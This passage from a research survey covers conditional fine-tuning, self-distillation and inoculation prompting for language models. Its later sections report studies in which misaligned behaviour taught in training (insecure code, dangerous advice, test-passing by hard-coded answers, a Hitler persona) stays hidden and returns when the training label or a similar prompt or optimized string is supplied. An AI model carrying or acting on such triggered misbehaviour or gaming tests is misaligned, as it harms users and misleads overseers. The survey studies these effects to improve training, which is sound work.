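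The second assumption causes a more basic problem. Suppose the model gives a wordy answer to the YES or NO question half the time. The user complains after 80% of the wordy answers and after 5% of the one-word answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a complaint followed a wordy answer is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 94%. An exactly Bayesian self-teacher would therefore give wordy answers a probability of 94%, and training towards it would make the model wordier.

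That target is right for a feedback-conditional policy, where the complaint describes the answer. SDPO does the opposite because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance, which the model has learned to follow. The proof thus assumes a self-teacher that behaves quite differently from the real one, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

### When feedback explains too little

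An agent gets a response from its environment after every action, such as a customer record or the output of a program. These responses look like ideal material for a self-teacher. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, and AppWorld, where agents write code to complete tasks in everyday apps. The paper's own method, SELF, is in the last row. The τ-bench figures are the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts.

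| | τ-bench, Qwen3-4B | τ-bench, Qwen3-8B | AppWorld, Qwen3-4B | AppWorld, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 22.6 |
| SDPO, environment's responses | 30.4 | 36.8 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| SDPO, with the true outcome added | 22.5 | 30.6 | 14.3 | 19.1 |
| GRPO | 33.3 | 39.1 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| SELF | 38.7 | 43.2 | 32.1 | 35.7 |

SDPO brought only small gains and did worse than GRPO throughout. GRPO used a reward for success, which the environment's responses don't include, but giving SDPO that kind of information made its results worse than no training.

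The gains are small because the self-teacher is hardly better than its student. On τ-bench, a plain self-teacher solved 30.1% of tasks with the feedback in view, while its student solved 29.4%. Feedback such as a customer's record doesn't show whether looking up the record was a good idea.

SELF adds a second loss term that trains the model to predict the environment's response to each action, much as an earlier method trained a model to predict critiques. With this term, the self-teacher solved 46.7% of tasks and the student 38.7%. A model trained only on prediction, without self-distillation, solved 20.1%, fewer than the untrained model. A model that can predict an action's result is presumably better at judging the action once it sees that result.

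A second difficulty is that correct answers may be too rare to show to the self-teacher. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, sampled only one answer per problem, so when an answer failed, there was no correct answer to the same problem to show the self-teacher. One task was to use an unfamiliar language to write small programs that check whether a tape of coloured symbols contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B solved 0.38% of these problems before training and 0.95% after SDPO.

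The proposed remedy, RESD, first has the model write an explanation of each failure. It then collects general lessons in a "playbook" that stays in the self-teacher's input for later problems, and it stores successful answers for reuse. RESD solved 35.8% of problems.

One example shows how the playbook works. The model had to write a program that accepts any tape containing the pattern BRBR. Its first attempt referred to a state that didn't exist, and the model recorded a rule of syntax in its reflection. The second attempt rejected tapes that began with another colour, so the model noted that it should skip such symbols. The third applied this advice too broadly and looped forever on an empty tape, and the fourth passed every test.

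Raw feedback can help even without a correct answer, however. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine very hard programming problems, which 64 ordinary samples would solve less than 3% of the time. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for a long conversation that included the feedback. Until the first success there was no correct answer to copy, so the error messages must have helped. But with only nine problems, each counts for about 11 percentage points, roughly SDPO's lead over repeated sampling, so this is modest evidence.

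RESD's accuracy began to fall after about 60 steps on a task about simulating bouncing objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest using RESD until some of the model's answers succeed and then switching to GRPO.

### When feedback gives the answer away

Giving the self-teacher too much information can be as harmful as giving it too little. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that looks up facts before answering a question. GRPO rewards the final answer, and a self-distillation term is meant to improve the individual search queries. The model makes five attempts at each question, and the self-teacher's input lists the queries from all five and marks each attempt as correct or incorrect.

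This list leaves out the documents that the searches found and the reasoning that followed. When the researchers included them, the average score over seven sets of questions fell from 42.8 to 39.8, below the 40.5 scored by AutoRefine, a similar method without self-distillation. The self-teacher could often find the answer in the documents, so it gave a high probability to skipping the search. The student, which did not have the documents, learned to search less.

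Other changes show what the self-teacher was using:

| Change to the self-teacher's input | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| No correct or incorrect marks | −1.4 |
| Marks shuffled at random | −2.3 |
| Only the correct attempts | −0.7 |
| Only the attempt in question | −1.0 |
| Only the documents from the current search | −3.4 |

Shuffling the marks removed the whole advantage over AutoRefine, so the gain depends on comparing good attempts with bad ones. Ma and colleagues point out that this comparison is impossible when all five attempts fail or all five succeed. When all five fail, GRPO also provides no training signal.

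A leak of this kind may also explain why SDPO's agents got worse when given the true outcome, though Guo and colleagues did not test this. If the self-teacher is told which refund the customer should get, it will favour issuing the refund at once, but the student still needs to look up the order first.

The same question arises in mathematics, where trainers often show the self-teacher a complete worked solution. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared such solutions with less specific help: the name of a strategy, a description of the problem that favours no method, its category, or just the final answer. The best choice varied with the task and the size of the student. They could not predict the result from how far apart the student and self-teacher were at the start.

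Some of the benefit may not depend on the solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites comparisons that found gains even without a solution to the problem at hand, and others in which structured guidance worked better than a full solution. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests caution because extra context changes how a self-teacher behaves as well as what it knows. For instance, a prompt with a worked solution may make the teacher's style brisker, and the student will copy that style along with anything useful.

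### Shorter reasoning and higher confidence

Models trained with SDPO write short answers. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong. A model trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues regard the hesitation as filler that good training removes.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that training a model to do without the label through self-distillation sometimes made its answers in mathematics shorter and less accurate, with drops in performance of up to 40%. They attribute this to the loss of expressions of uncertainty. A self-teacher that is given the solution doesn't need to check its work, so it assigns a low probability to phrases like "wait, let me check that", and the student stops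 using them. But the student doesn't have the solution, and may need those checks to catch its mistakes.

Both findings can be true. According to Kim and colleagues, richer information in the self-teacher's input suppresses more of the uncertainty, which brings quick gains when training covers a narrow range of problems but hurts performance on unfamiliar ones. The science questions in the SDPO tests came from the same collection as the training questions, so gains would be expected there. The search experiments also fit this account. The average score fell by 0.7 points when Ma and colleagues applied self-distillation to the model's reasoning and answers as well as its queries.

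The same mismatch affects the confidence a model states in its answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time without a hint and 95% with one. A self-teacher with the hint is right to be 95% confident, but a student that copies this figure without the hint is far too confident. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this and conclude that self-distillation systematically leads to severe overconfidence.

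Their measurements are less alarming than that conclusion. The gap in this table is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a well-calibrated model would have a gap near zero.

| | Confidence before | Confidence after SDPO | Gap before | Gap after SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% | 93.5% | 58.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% | 97.3% | 32.4 | 31.1 |
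| Olmo3-7B, science | 83.1% | 94.9% | 49.3 | 31.9 |
| Olmo3-7B, tool use | 91.1% | 98.5% | 36.7 | 30.5 |

Confidence rose in every case, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. The models were already badly overconfident before this training. Still, when a model averages 98.5% confidence and is right about two thirds of the time, its confidence does little to help users decide which answers to check.

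Zhang, Peng and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the rest of the training unchanged. The trainer samples several answers from the student, without feedback in the input, and calculates the fraction that are correct. It then replaces the student's stated confidence with that fraction, such as 0.375 for three correct answers out of eight, and makes the same change in the self-teacher's input. The student then learns its reasoning from the self-teacher and its confidence from its own success rate. With this change to SDPO, the gaps for Qwen3-8B were −3.3 points on science and −5.7 on tool use, so the model had become slightly underconfident. Olmo3-7B remained overconfident, by 22.7 points on science and 11.0 on tool use.

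## Choosing the condition at use, and the behaviour labelled bad

Unlike a self-distilled model, a model trained with scores, tokens or comments in its input needs one of these when it is used. The operator usually chooses this condition and can insert it where the user doesn't see it.

### What to ask for

The simplest choice is a fixed "good" token, as in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining. Quark uses the token for its top group, which is a higher standard, and Luo and colleagues use a sentence from their pool of praise. All of these conditions appear in the training data, so the model has seen examples of what they mean.

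A model asked for a score higher than any in its training data has seen no examples of that score. Schmidhuber proposed asking for as much as twice the best result so far, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what the policy does in response to such a request. If the scores in training ran from 0 to 8, no term in the loss covers a request for 12, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

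The tests of such requests come from agents with numerical rewards, not from language models:

- In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent balancing a pole on a cart earned roughly the reward requested, with a slight shortfall near the top of the range. Asking for "more than" an amount usually brought only marginally more.
- *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared requests for 0.8 and 1.0 times the best recorded reward with requests for one and two times an expert's reward. No single request was best on every dataset. On two datasets of simulated walking, the best request was the highest recorded reward itself.
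- *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) trained a separate function to choose the request. More ambitious requests generally helped within a reasonable range, but extreme ones could reduce performance.

It seems safer to request a reward near the top of the recorded range, collect new samples and then raise the request. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) does this by gradually shifting its distribution of requested rewards upwards. Quark's repeated ranking has the same effect. Neither method relies on the network to generalise far beyond its data.

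### Guidance

An operator can also exaggerate the effect of a label without asking for an unseen score. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generators, compares the model's predictions with and without a condition. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied it to language models. In the form given by *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), the new score for each possible next token w is

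log p(w | no label) + γ [log p(w | good) − log p(w | no label)],

which the software then converts back into probabilities. At γ = 1 this is the ordinary conditioned model. A larger γ favours tokens that the good label makes more likely.

A model trained on failures offers a sharper contrast, because the bad label can replace the missing one:

log p(w | bad) + γ [log p(w | good) − log p(w | bad)].

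The formula from the second section shows what this would do if the software could apply it to whole outputs. Let q be an output's chance of praise. The good mode is then proportional to π_ref · q and the bad mode to π_ref · (1 − q). Guidance against no label gives π_ref · q^γ, which for γ = 2 is the same as two rounds of training. Guidance against the bad label gives π_ref · q^γ / (1 − q)^(γ−1). For the three answers in the earlier example, the results are:

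| | Chance of praise | Good label alone | Against no label, γ = 2 | Against the bad label, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Praise rate | | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Here the failures are useful even if training on them did not improve the good mode, because the software can use what the model learned from them to avoid similar outputs. But the model generates text one token at a time, so the real result only approximates this table, and each token requires two sets of predictions instead of one.

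Guidance can also make nonsense more likely. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 under the good label and 0.4 under the bad one, while another has 0.001 under the good label and 0.00001 under the bad one. Under the good label alone, the first token is 300 times as likely as the second. With γ = 2, it is only about twice as likely, because the second token is so rare under the bad label. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* therefore excludes tokens that have a very low probability under the conditioned model.

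Most of the evidence again comes from agents. *STEVE-1* (2023) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a goal in its input, but left the goal out 10% of the time so that the agent also learned to act without one. Strong guidance, equivalent to γ = 4, made it two to three times better at collecting items than an agent trained without the omissions, though no better at travelling far. *GATS* (2024) omitted the text only 2% of the time and reports consistent gains at γ = 1.5. Both papers compare a goal with no goal, so they are only indirect evidence for contrasting good text with bad.

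### When the label is missing

If the trainer sometimes omits the label at random, the model learns to imitate all the reference model's outputs when it sees no label. A user who forgets the label therefore gets roughly the reference model, without the improvement. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that their pretrained model did about as well as an ordinary one when the prompt had no label. The outcome is better if the trainer samples the outputs with a praising label in the prompt, because the model then learns to imitate those better outputs even without a label.

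If every training example had a label, the objective doesn't determine how the model behaves without one. The model may still behave like the reference model, or it may mix its good and bad modes in unpredictable proportions. Luo and colleagues suggest using an empty comment as a neutral condition but haven't tested it. Automatically inserting the good label avoids the problem.

### Asking for a bad answer

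The clearest test of whether a model follows its labels is to ask it for a bad result. Luo and colleagues put four kinds of comment into the trained model's input and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but not on these labels. For that model, they put the comment in a sentence saying that its answer should be expected to get that critique.

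| Comment in the input | Feedback-conditional policy | Instruct model | Policy's average length | Policy's answers with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 76.2% | 605 | 22.7% |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 77.4% | 1,442 | 55.6% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 77.5% | 722 | 46.3% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 76.6% | 659 | 74.3% |

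When prompted with praise, the model whose training included bad answers did better than the base model, which scored 63.8%. It also came close to filtered fine-tuning, which used only correct answers and scored 69.2% on the same problems. Training on bad answers therefore did little harm here, but it brought no visible benefit.

The policy can still produce the behaviour labelled bad when prompted for it. When the prompt contains a blaming comment, the policy loses about three quarters of its accuracy, while the instruct model, a similar model without this training, barely changes. The training must therefore have taught the policy to respond to these comments.

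The comment in the last row calls the answer correct and clear, yet accuracy is almost 15 points lower than under unmixed praise and below the base model's. Perhaps answers with superfluous code were more often wrong in the training data, and the network associated the code with those errors more strongly than it associated the word "correct" with right answers. An operator should test each sentence of praise before using it, especially one that mentions anything besides quality.

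### Labelling behaviour in order to suppress it

A model's ability to produce bad outputs when given the bad label matters little in mathematics, but it matters more when those outputs are insults, sabotaged code or dangerous advice. One view is that labelling such outputs makes them safer to train on, because the model learns to associate them with the label instead of with its ordinary behaviour.

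Inoculation prompting puts this view into practice. The trainer runs SFT on examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour, and removes the instruction at use. The model is supposed to behave well when this label is absent. Two groups published the idea in October 2025 under the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not to use capitals.

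They propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. SFT's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.001, its loss is 6.9, and training changes the network a lot to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1, leaving little to learn about Spanish. If they are right, the network never learns much of the behaviour, which would be better than learning it and tying it to a label.

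Tan and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced the rate from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the protection remained even with the prompt present at test time. But Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so the general prompt had limited the wider misbehaviour but not the narrow habit.

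The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), targeted narrow habits directly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than the original model, although every training example used a hard-coded answer. The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' mistakes, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

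It has several weaknesses, though:

- Small changes in wording matter. In the test of agreement with mistaken users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".
- The trainer has to know the behaviour in advance, and prompts that elicit it more strongly before training tend to inoculate better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to elicit harmful behaviour at all, possibly because the model refuses.
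- In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection in two of the four settings.
- Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request than models trained on the same data without inoculation.

Suppressing a behaviour also doesn't teach the model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that, on a version of the same test designed to prevent shortcuts, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim.

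Some of the apparent benefit may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied seven setups and argue that any fixed prompt in training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so that removing it weakens wanted and unwanted traits alike. When they varied the wording, the wanted trait came back, but so did more of the unwanted one. The meaning must still matter, since both of the 2025 groups found irrelevant prompts much less effective.

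Hindsight labels are easier to make specific than inoculation prompts because their author has already seen the output. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general inoculation prompts worked well in Anthropic's RL but that SFT needed quite specific ones.

### How the behaviour comes back

The opposing view is that the network has learned the behaviour and may show it whenever the input resembles the label. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with the "malicious, evil" instruction as inoculation, and then tried other system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model). Even with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

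In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" worked in nine of ten training runs, and most of those nine models made the claim in at most 1% of answers. But when the training instruction was put back in the prompt, they made it nearly 100% of the time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the claim back at substantial rates.

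Results varied widely between runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt confined the behaviour to instructions very close to the original. The leak is therefore not inevitable, but a trainer can't assume that a particular model is free of it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly tend to produce internal activity similar to the training prompt's. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts does, so trainers can use it to look for dangerous prompts.

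Training on the model's own outputs, as most hindsight methods do, somewhat reduces the spread of bad behaviour to other questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely when instructed to. With that instruction present, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers and 21.6% if another model had written them. After it trained on its own answers, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction had no effect. The benefit was also substantial for DeepSeek-V3.1, but absent for Qwen3-32B.

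Leaving the bad data unlabelled doesn't solve the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The model had evidently treated the coding format as a label, although nobody had supplied one. For a model trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 harmless examples made misaligned answers less frequent but didn't eliminate them. With the coding prompt, the rate was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

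The two views are less opposed than they seem, because labelling often makes bad behaviour much rarer by default, but the behaviour can still return when the model is given the label or something like it. Labelling is a good choice if the alternative is to train on the same data without labels, but a poor one if the trainer could have left the data out.

### Keeping the bad mode out of reach

An operator can insert the good condition and prevent users from adding another. This is fairly easy with a reserved token, because the software can remove the token from users' messages. Written labels are harder to block, since anyone can type "your answers are incoherent". Luo and colleagues mark their comments with special tokens, which a filter could remove, but they didn't test whether the same words work without the tokens.

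In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) use a label that nobody can type. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its numerical representation, with the rest of the model frozen, until it stands for the unwanted behaviour. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before deployment.

They fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. Typing the English label made Qwen3.6-27B give misaligned answers 32% of the time if it had been inoculated in English, and 0.1% of the time if it had been inoculated with the token. On sports and finance, the most effective of 21 typed prompts raised the danger score at most 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

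The method failed on other tasks. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time without being asked to, hardly less than the 29.8% without inoculation. When asked for harassment, it scored 0.50, twice as high as with inoculation in English. An attacker with access to the models' weights could also find strings that restored much of the dangerous advice in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without removing it. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, so these limits matter for widely used models.

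Teaching the model about a special token earlier brings no clear advantage. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a "quarantine" context. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice in that context. Outside the context, the model gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't seen the documents. However, ordinary inoculation prompting did better, similar wording reactivated the behaviour, and the result didn't hold reliably for models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

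### Dropping the worst outputs, or keeping only the good mode

Inoculation is meant for data in which wanted and unwanted traits occur together, such as well-documented code with a security hole. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested six cases of this kind, with only 5% of the examples free of the unwanted trait. Training on these clean examples alone taught the model much less of the wanted trait. It worked better to repeat the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, pair them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculate the rest. This reduced the unwanted trait more than plain inoculation did in all six cases. But when 20 times as many clean examples were available, models trained on those alone showed less of the unwanted trait on average.

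Treating a bad example as clean when sorting the data made the unwanted trait much more common, but inoculating a clean example did little harm. A trainer who is unsure about an output should therefore give it the bad label.

Hindsight labels usually give the trainer more choice, because each sampled output is a separate example that can be left out. Luo and colleagues found that training their offline model on wrong answers gave it no advantage over filtered fine-tuning. If that holds more widely, the trainer loses little by dropping the few harmful outputs, and can keep those that are only clumsy or mistaken. Pretraining may be different, since Maini and colleagues found that removing all unsafe text made their model less safe.

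The trainer can also distil the good mode into a new model by sampling outputs under the good label, checking them, and running SFT on them without any label. If the new model starts from the reference model, it never trains on an output labelled bad, and its users don't need to supply a condition. Starting from the model trained with labels instead would resemble the harmless training that left traces in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

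After distillation, users can no longer choose between labels, and some of the behaviour labelled bad may remain. Tan and colleagues discuss subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't seem to show it. A distilled model therefore needs the same tests as the original, including prompts that resemble the old bad labels.

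## Testing whether the training worked

A model can score higher after training on labelled outputs for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as more practice at the task or copying its own best answers. Before comparing methods, the trainer can run a quick test of whether the model has learned what the labels mean.

Let q again be the chance that an output y earns praise, and m the reference model's overall praise rate. If training has reached the target given by Bayes' rule, then

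log π(y | x, good) − log π(y | x, bad) = log[q / (1 − q)] − log[m / (1 − m)].

For answers A, B and C in the earlier example, the right-hand side is −1.35, 0.85 and 3.04, so it ranks them in the order of the reader's preferences. The trainer can compute the left-hand side for graded outputs that were not in the training data and check whether the praised ones get higher values. If every value is close to zero, the model is not using the label. A model that passes this test may still be no better than one trained with a simpler method.

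### Comparisons that isolate the label

Three other training runs on the same sampled outputs help separate the label's effect from other causes. The second column shows the praise rate each run would reach in the earlier example with unlimited data, compared with 0.54 for the labelled model.

| Training run | Praise rate | What a win over this run rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same outputs without labels | 0.30 | that practice at the task explains the gain |
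| The same outputs with shuffled labels | 0.30 | that any extra text in the prompt would have helped |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 0.54 | that the good outputs alone explain the gain |

The first two runs should be easy to beat, because without informative labels the model only learns to imitate the reference model. Filtered fine-tuning is harder to beat, because it has the same target as the labelled model. Comparisons with only the first two runs can show that the labels contain information, but not that training on the failures helped.

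Shuffling labels among answers to the same question is best because it keeps the large share of bad labels on hard questions and removes only the link between each answer and its label.

For a fair comparison, the filtered baseline also needs enough training. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each of 1,000 problems and 30% of them pass. Filtering leaves 2,400 examples while labelling keeps all 8,000, so one pass over the data gives the labelled model more than three times as many updates. The trainer can run the filtered baseline twice, once with the same number of passes as the labelled model and once with the same number of updates, and report the better result.

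Tests of training on written comments need one more control, which replaces each comment with a bare "correct" or "wrong". *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind at the revision stage, using training questions that models still failed in all four attempts after RL. The models revised their answers after receiving a bare verdict, a verdict with the correct final answer, or a step-by-step evaluation written by a model. All three kinds of critique led to some correct revisions. A gain from training on full comments is therefore weak evidence that their wording helps until someone has also tried training on bare verdicts.

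Confirming a small difference between two models also requires repeated training runs. On 500 problems, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of two percentage points. If we treat the two scores as independent, they must differ by nearly six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

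### Against DPO on the same preferences

RLHF, DPO and GRPO differ from conditional fine-tuning in too many ways for a comparison with them to isolate the effect of the label. They are still necessary baselines, because the comparison shows whether someone with the same feedback and computing budget should choose another method.

People who invent a method tend to tune it more carefully than its rivals, so outside tests are especially valuable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, ran one on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They combined three collections of human feedback and trained each model in four ways:

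- Conditional fine-tuning used "good" and "bad" tokens, as in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining.
- SLiC combined ordinary language modelling with a loss that demands a margin between the preferred and the rejected answer.
- DPO trained on the pairs directly.
- A simplified PPO trained on the recorded answers, with a reward of 1 for preferred ones and −1 for rejected ones.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with preferred answers from the dataset. DPO and the simplified PPO matched or beat the other two methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Only DPO and PPO brought any model to a 50% win rate, and only with the two largest Llama models. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the four methods did much better than plain SFT.

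Ethayarajh and colleagues point to a difference in the losses. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, DPO's loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2 for any model and any pair. From then on it depends only on how far the model has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Conditional fine-tuning has no such reference point, and it raises the probability of the rejected answer too, under the "bad" token.

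There may be a simpler explanation for part of DPO's lead, which is that it moves the model further. Suppose the reference model gives answers a and b equally often, and 60% of raters prefer a. Of the answers labelled "good", 60% are then a, so a conditional model asked for a good answer gives a 60% of the time. For DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues derive the optimum

π(a | x) / π(b | x) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β) · π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x),

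where p is the share of raters who prefer a. They set β to 0.1, which makes the ratio 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model gives a 98% of the time. With β at 1 it would give a 60% of the time, exactly like the conditional model. In theory, ten rounds of conditioning or guidance with γ = 10 would take the conditional model as far as DPO, but the experiment included neither.

The baseline was weak in other ways too. The researchers used DPO's default learning rate for every method unless they noted otherwise, although they found that the learning rate affected results more than any other setting. The answers came from existing datasets, so no model learned from its own samples. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, and in a separate test with other models it agreed with individual human judgements only 66–69% of the time. The experiment is good evidence against a single round of training with good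 and bad tokens on recorded preferences, but it provides little evidence about repeated sampling or written labels.

KTO, the method the paper is named after, is the closest alternative to training with good and bad tokens because it needs only one verdict per output. It raises the probability of good outputs relative to the reference model and lowers that of bad ones, and users of the trained model don't have to supply a label. KTO matched or exceeded DPO's performance in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving ten bad answers for every good one. Bad outputs can evidently be useful when the method makes them less likely. These results come from KTO's inventors, but for a trainer who has only good/bad verdicts and always wants the good answer, KTO looks like a better first choice than conditional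 fine-tuning.

Other outside sources add less to the comparison. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a framework for testing methods on simulated human feedback, including a good/bad token method, Quark, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes on the best of several samples. However, its version of Quark trains only on the top group, so its results can't show whether the lower groups help. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) considers Chain of Hindsight's prompts insufficient to make a model recognise what people prefer. This is a survey's judgement, and settling the question would take a direct test against DPO on the same preferences.

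### Against methods that keep sampling

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) measured how much filtered fine-tuning improves when it is repeated on fresh samples, the control missing from Luo and colleagues' experiments. The paper compared GRPO with a carefully tuned version of filtered fine-tuning, using three training runs for each condition. On a curated set of prompts, GRPO's test accuracy was 10.9 percentage points higher. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning, each on samples from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%.

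If repetition also recovered 30% of the gap between the two methods in Luo and colleagues' mathematics experiments, repeated filtering would score about 33 there, well below the feedback-conditional policy's 38.7. The labels would then explain some of the difference. This is only a rough estimate, because *Is it RL or Data?* tests one family of artificial tasks on one base model, and its repeated run had only three rounds.

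GRPO also led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on mixed ones, where both methods had the same budget of sampled answers. The researchers disclose that they added these two comparisons after seeing the test results. They had recorded a prediction that curated prompts would help filtered fine-tuning, but it did 2.7 points worse on them than on the full mixture. Recording the prediction beforehand makes this result more credible, because nobody could have changed the hypothesis afterwards to fit it.

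### Labels in published recipes

Several documented models from 2025 and 2026 were trained with labels at some stage, including those pretrained by Maini and colleagues and by Castillo and colleagues and, according to Africa and Holmes, some Claude models. These uses of labels all differ from the basic procedure, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on its own graded outputs and then asks it for the good grade. Most of the models researchers have trained that way, such as Luo and colleagues', were experiments on the method itself. These few cases can't show how common the procedure is among developers.

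Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) could easily have used hindsight labels in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, but didn't. Their model, Resonance-8B, predicts the main product of a chemical reaction. It began as Qwen3-8B, which got 1.2% of test reactions right, and reached 31.0% after SFT on explanations by a stronger model. It then wrote eight answers for each of 40,000 training reactions, and a program compared every predicted molecule with the recorded one. Filtered fine-tuning on 47,492 correct answers out of the 320,000 raised accuracy to 38.9%.

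The researchers used wrong answers only in the last stage. They sampled again and ran DPO on pairs of a correct answer and a wrong one, choosing the wrong answer whose molecule was most similar to the correct one. This raised accuracy to 42.8%. DPO without the earlier filtered stage achieved only about half of the two stages' combined gain. Conditional fine-tuning on the same samples would be a good test, since a program provides the labels and both alternatives already have published scores.

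### Raters who cannot see the consequences

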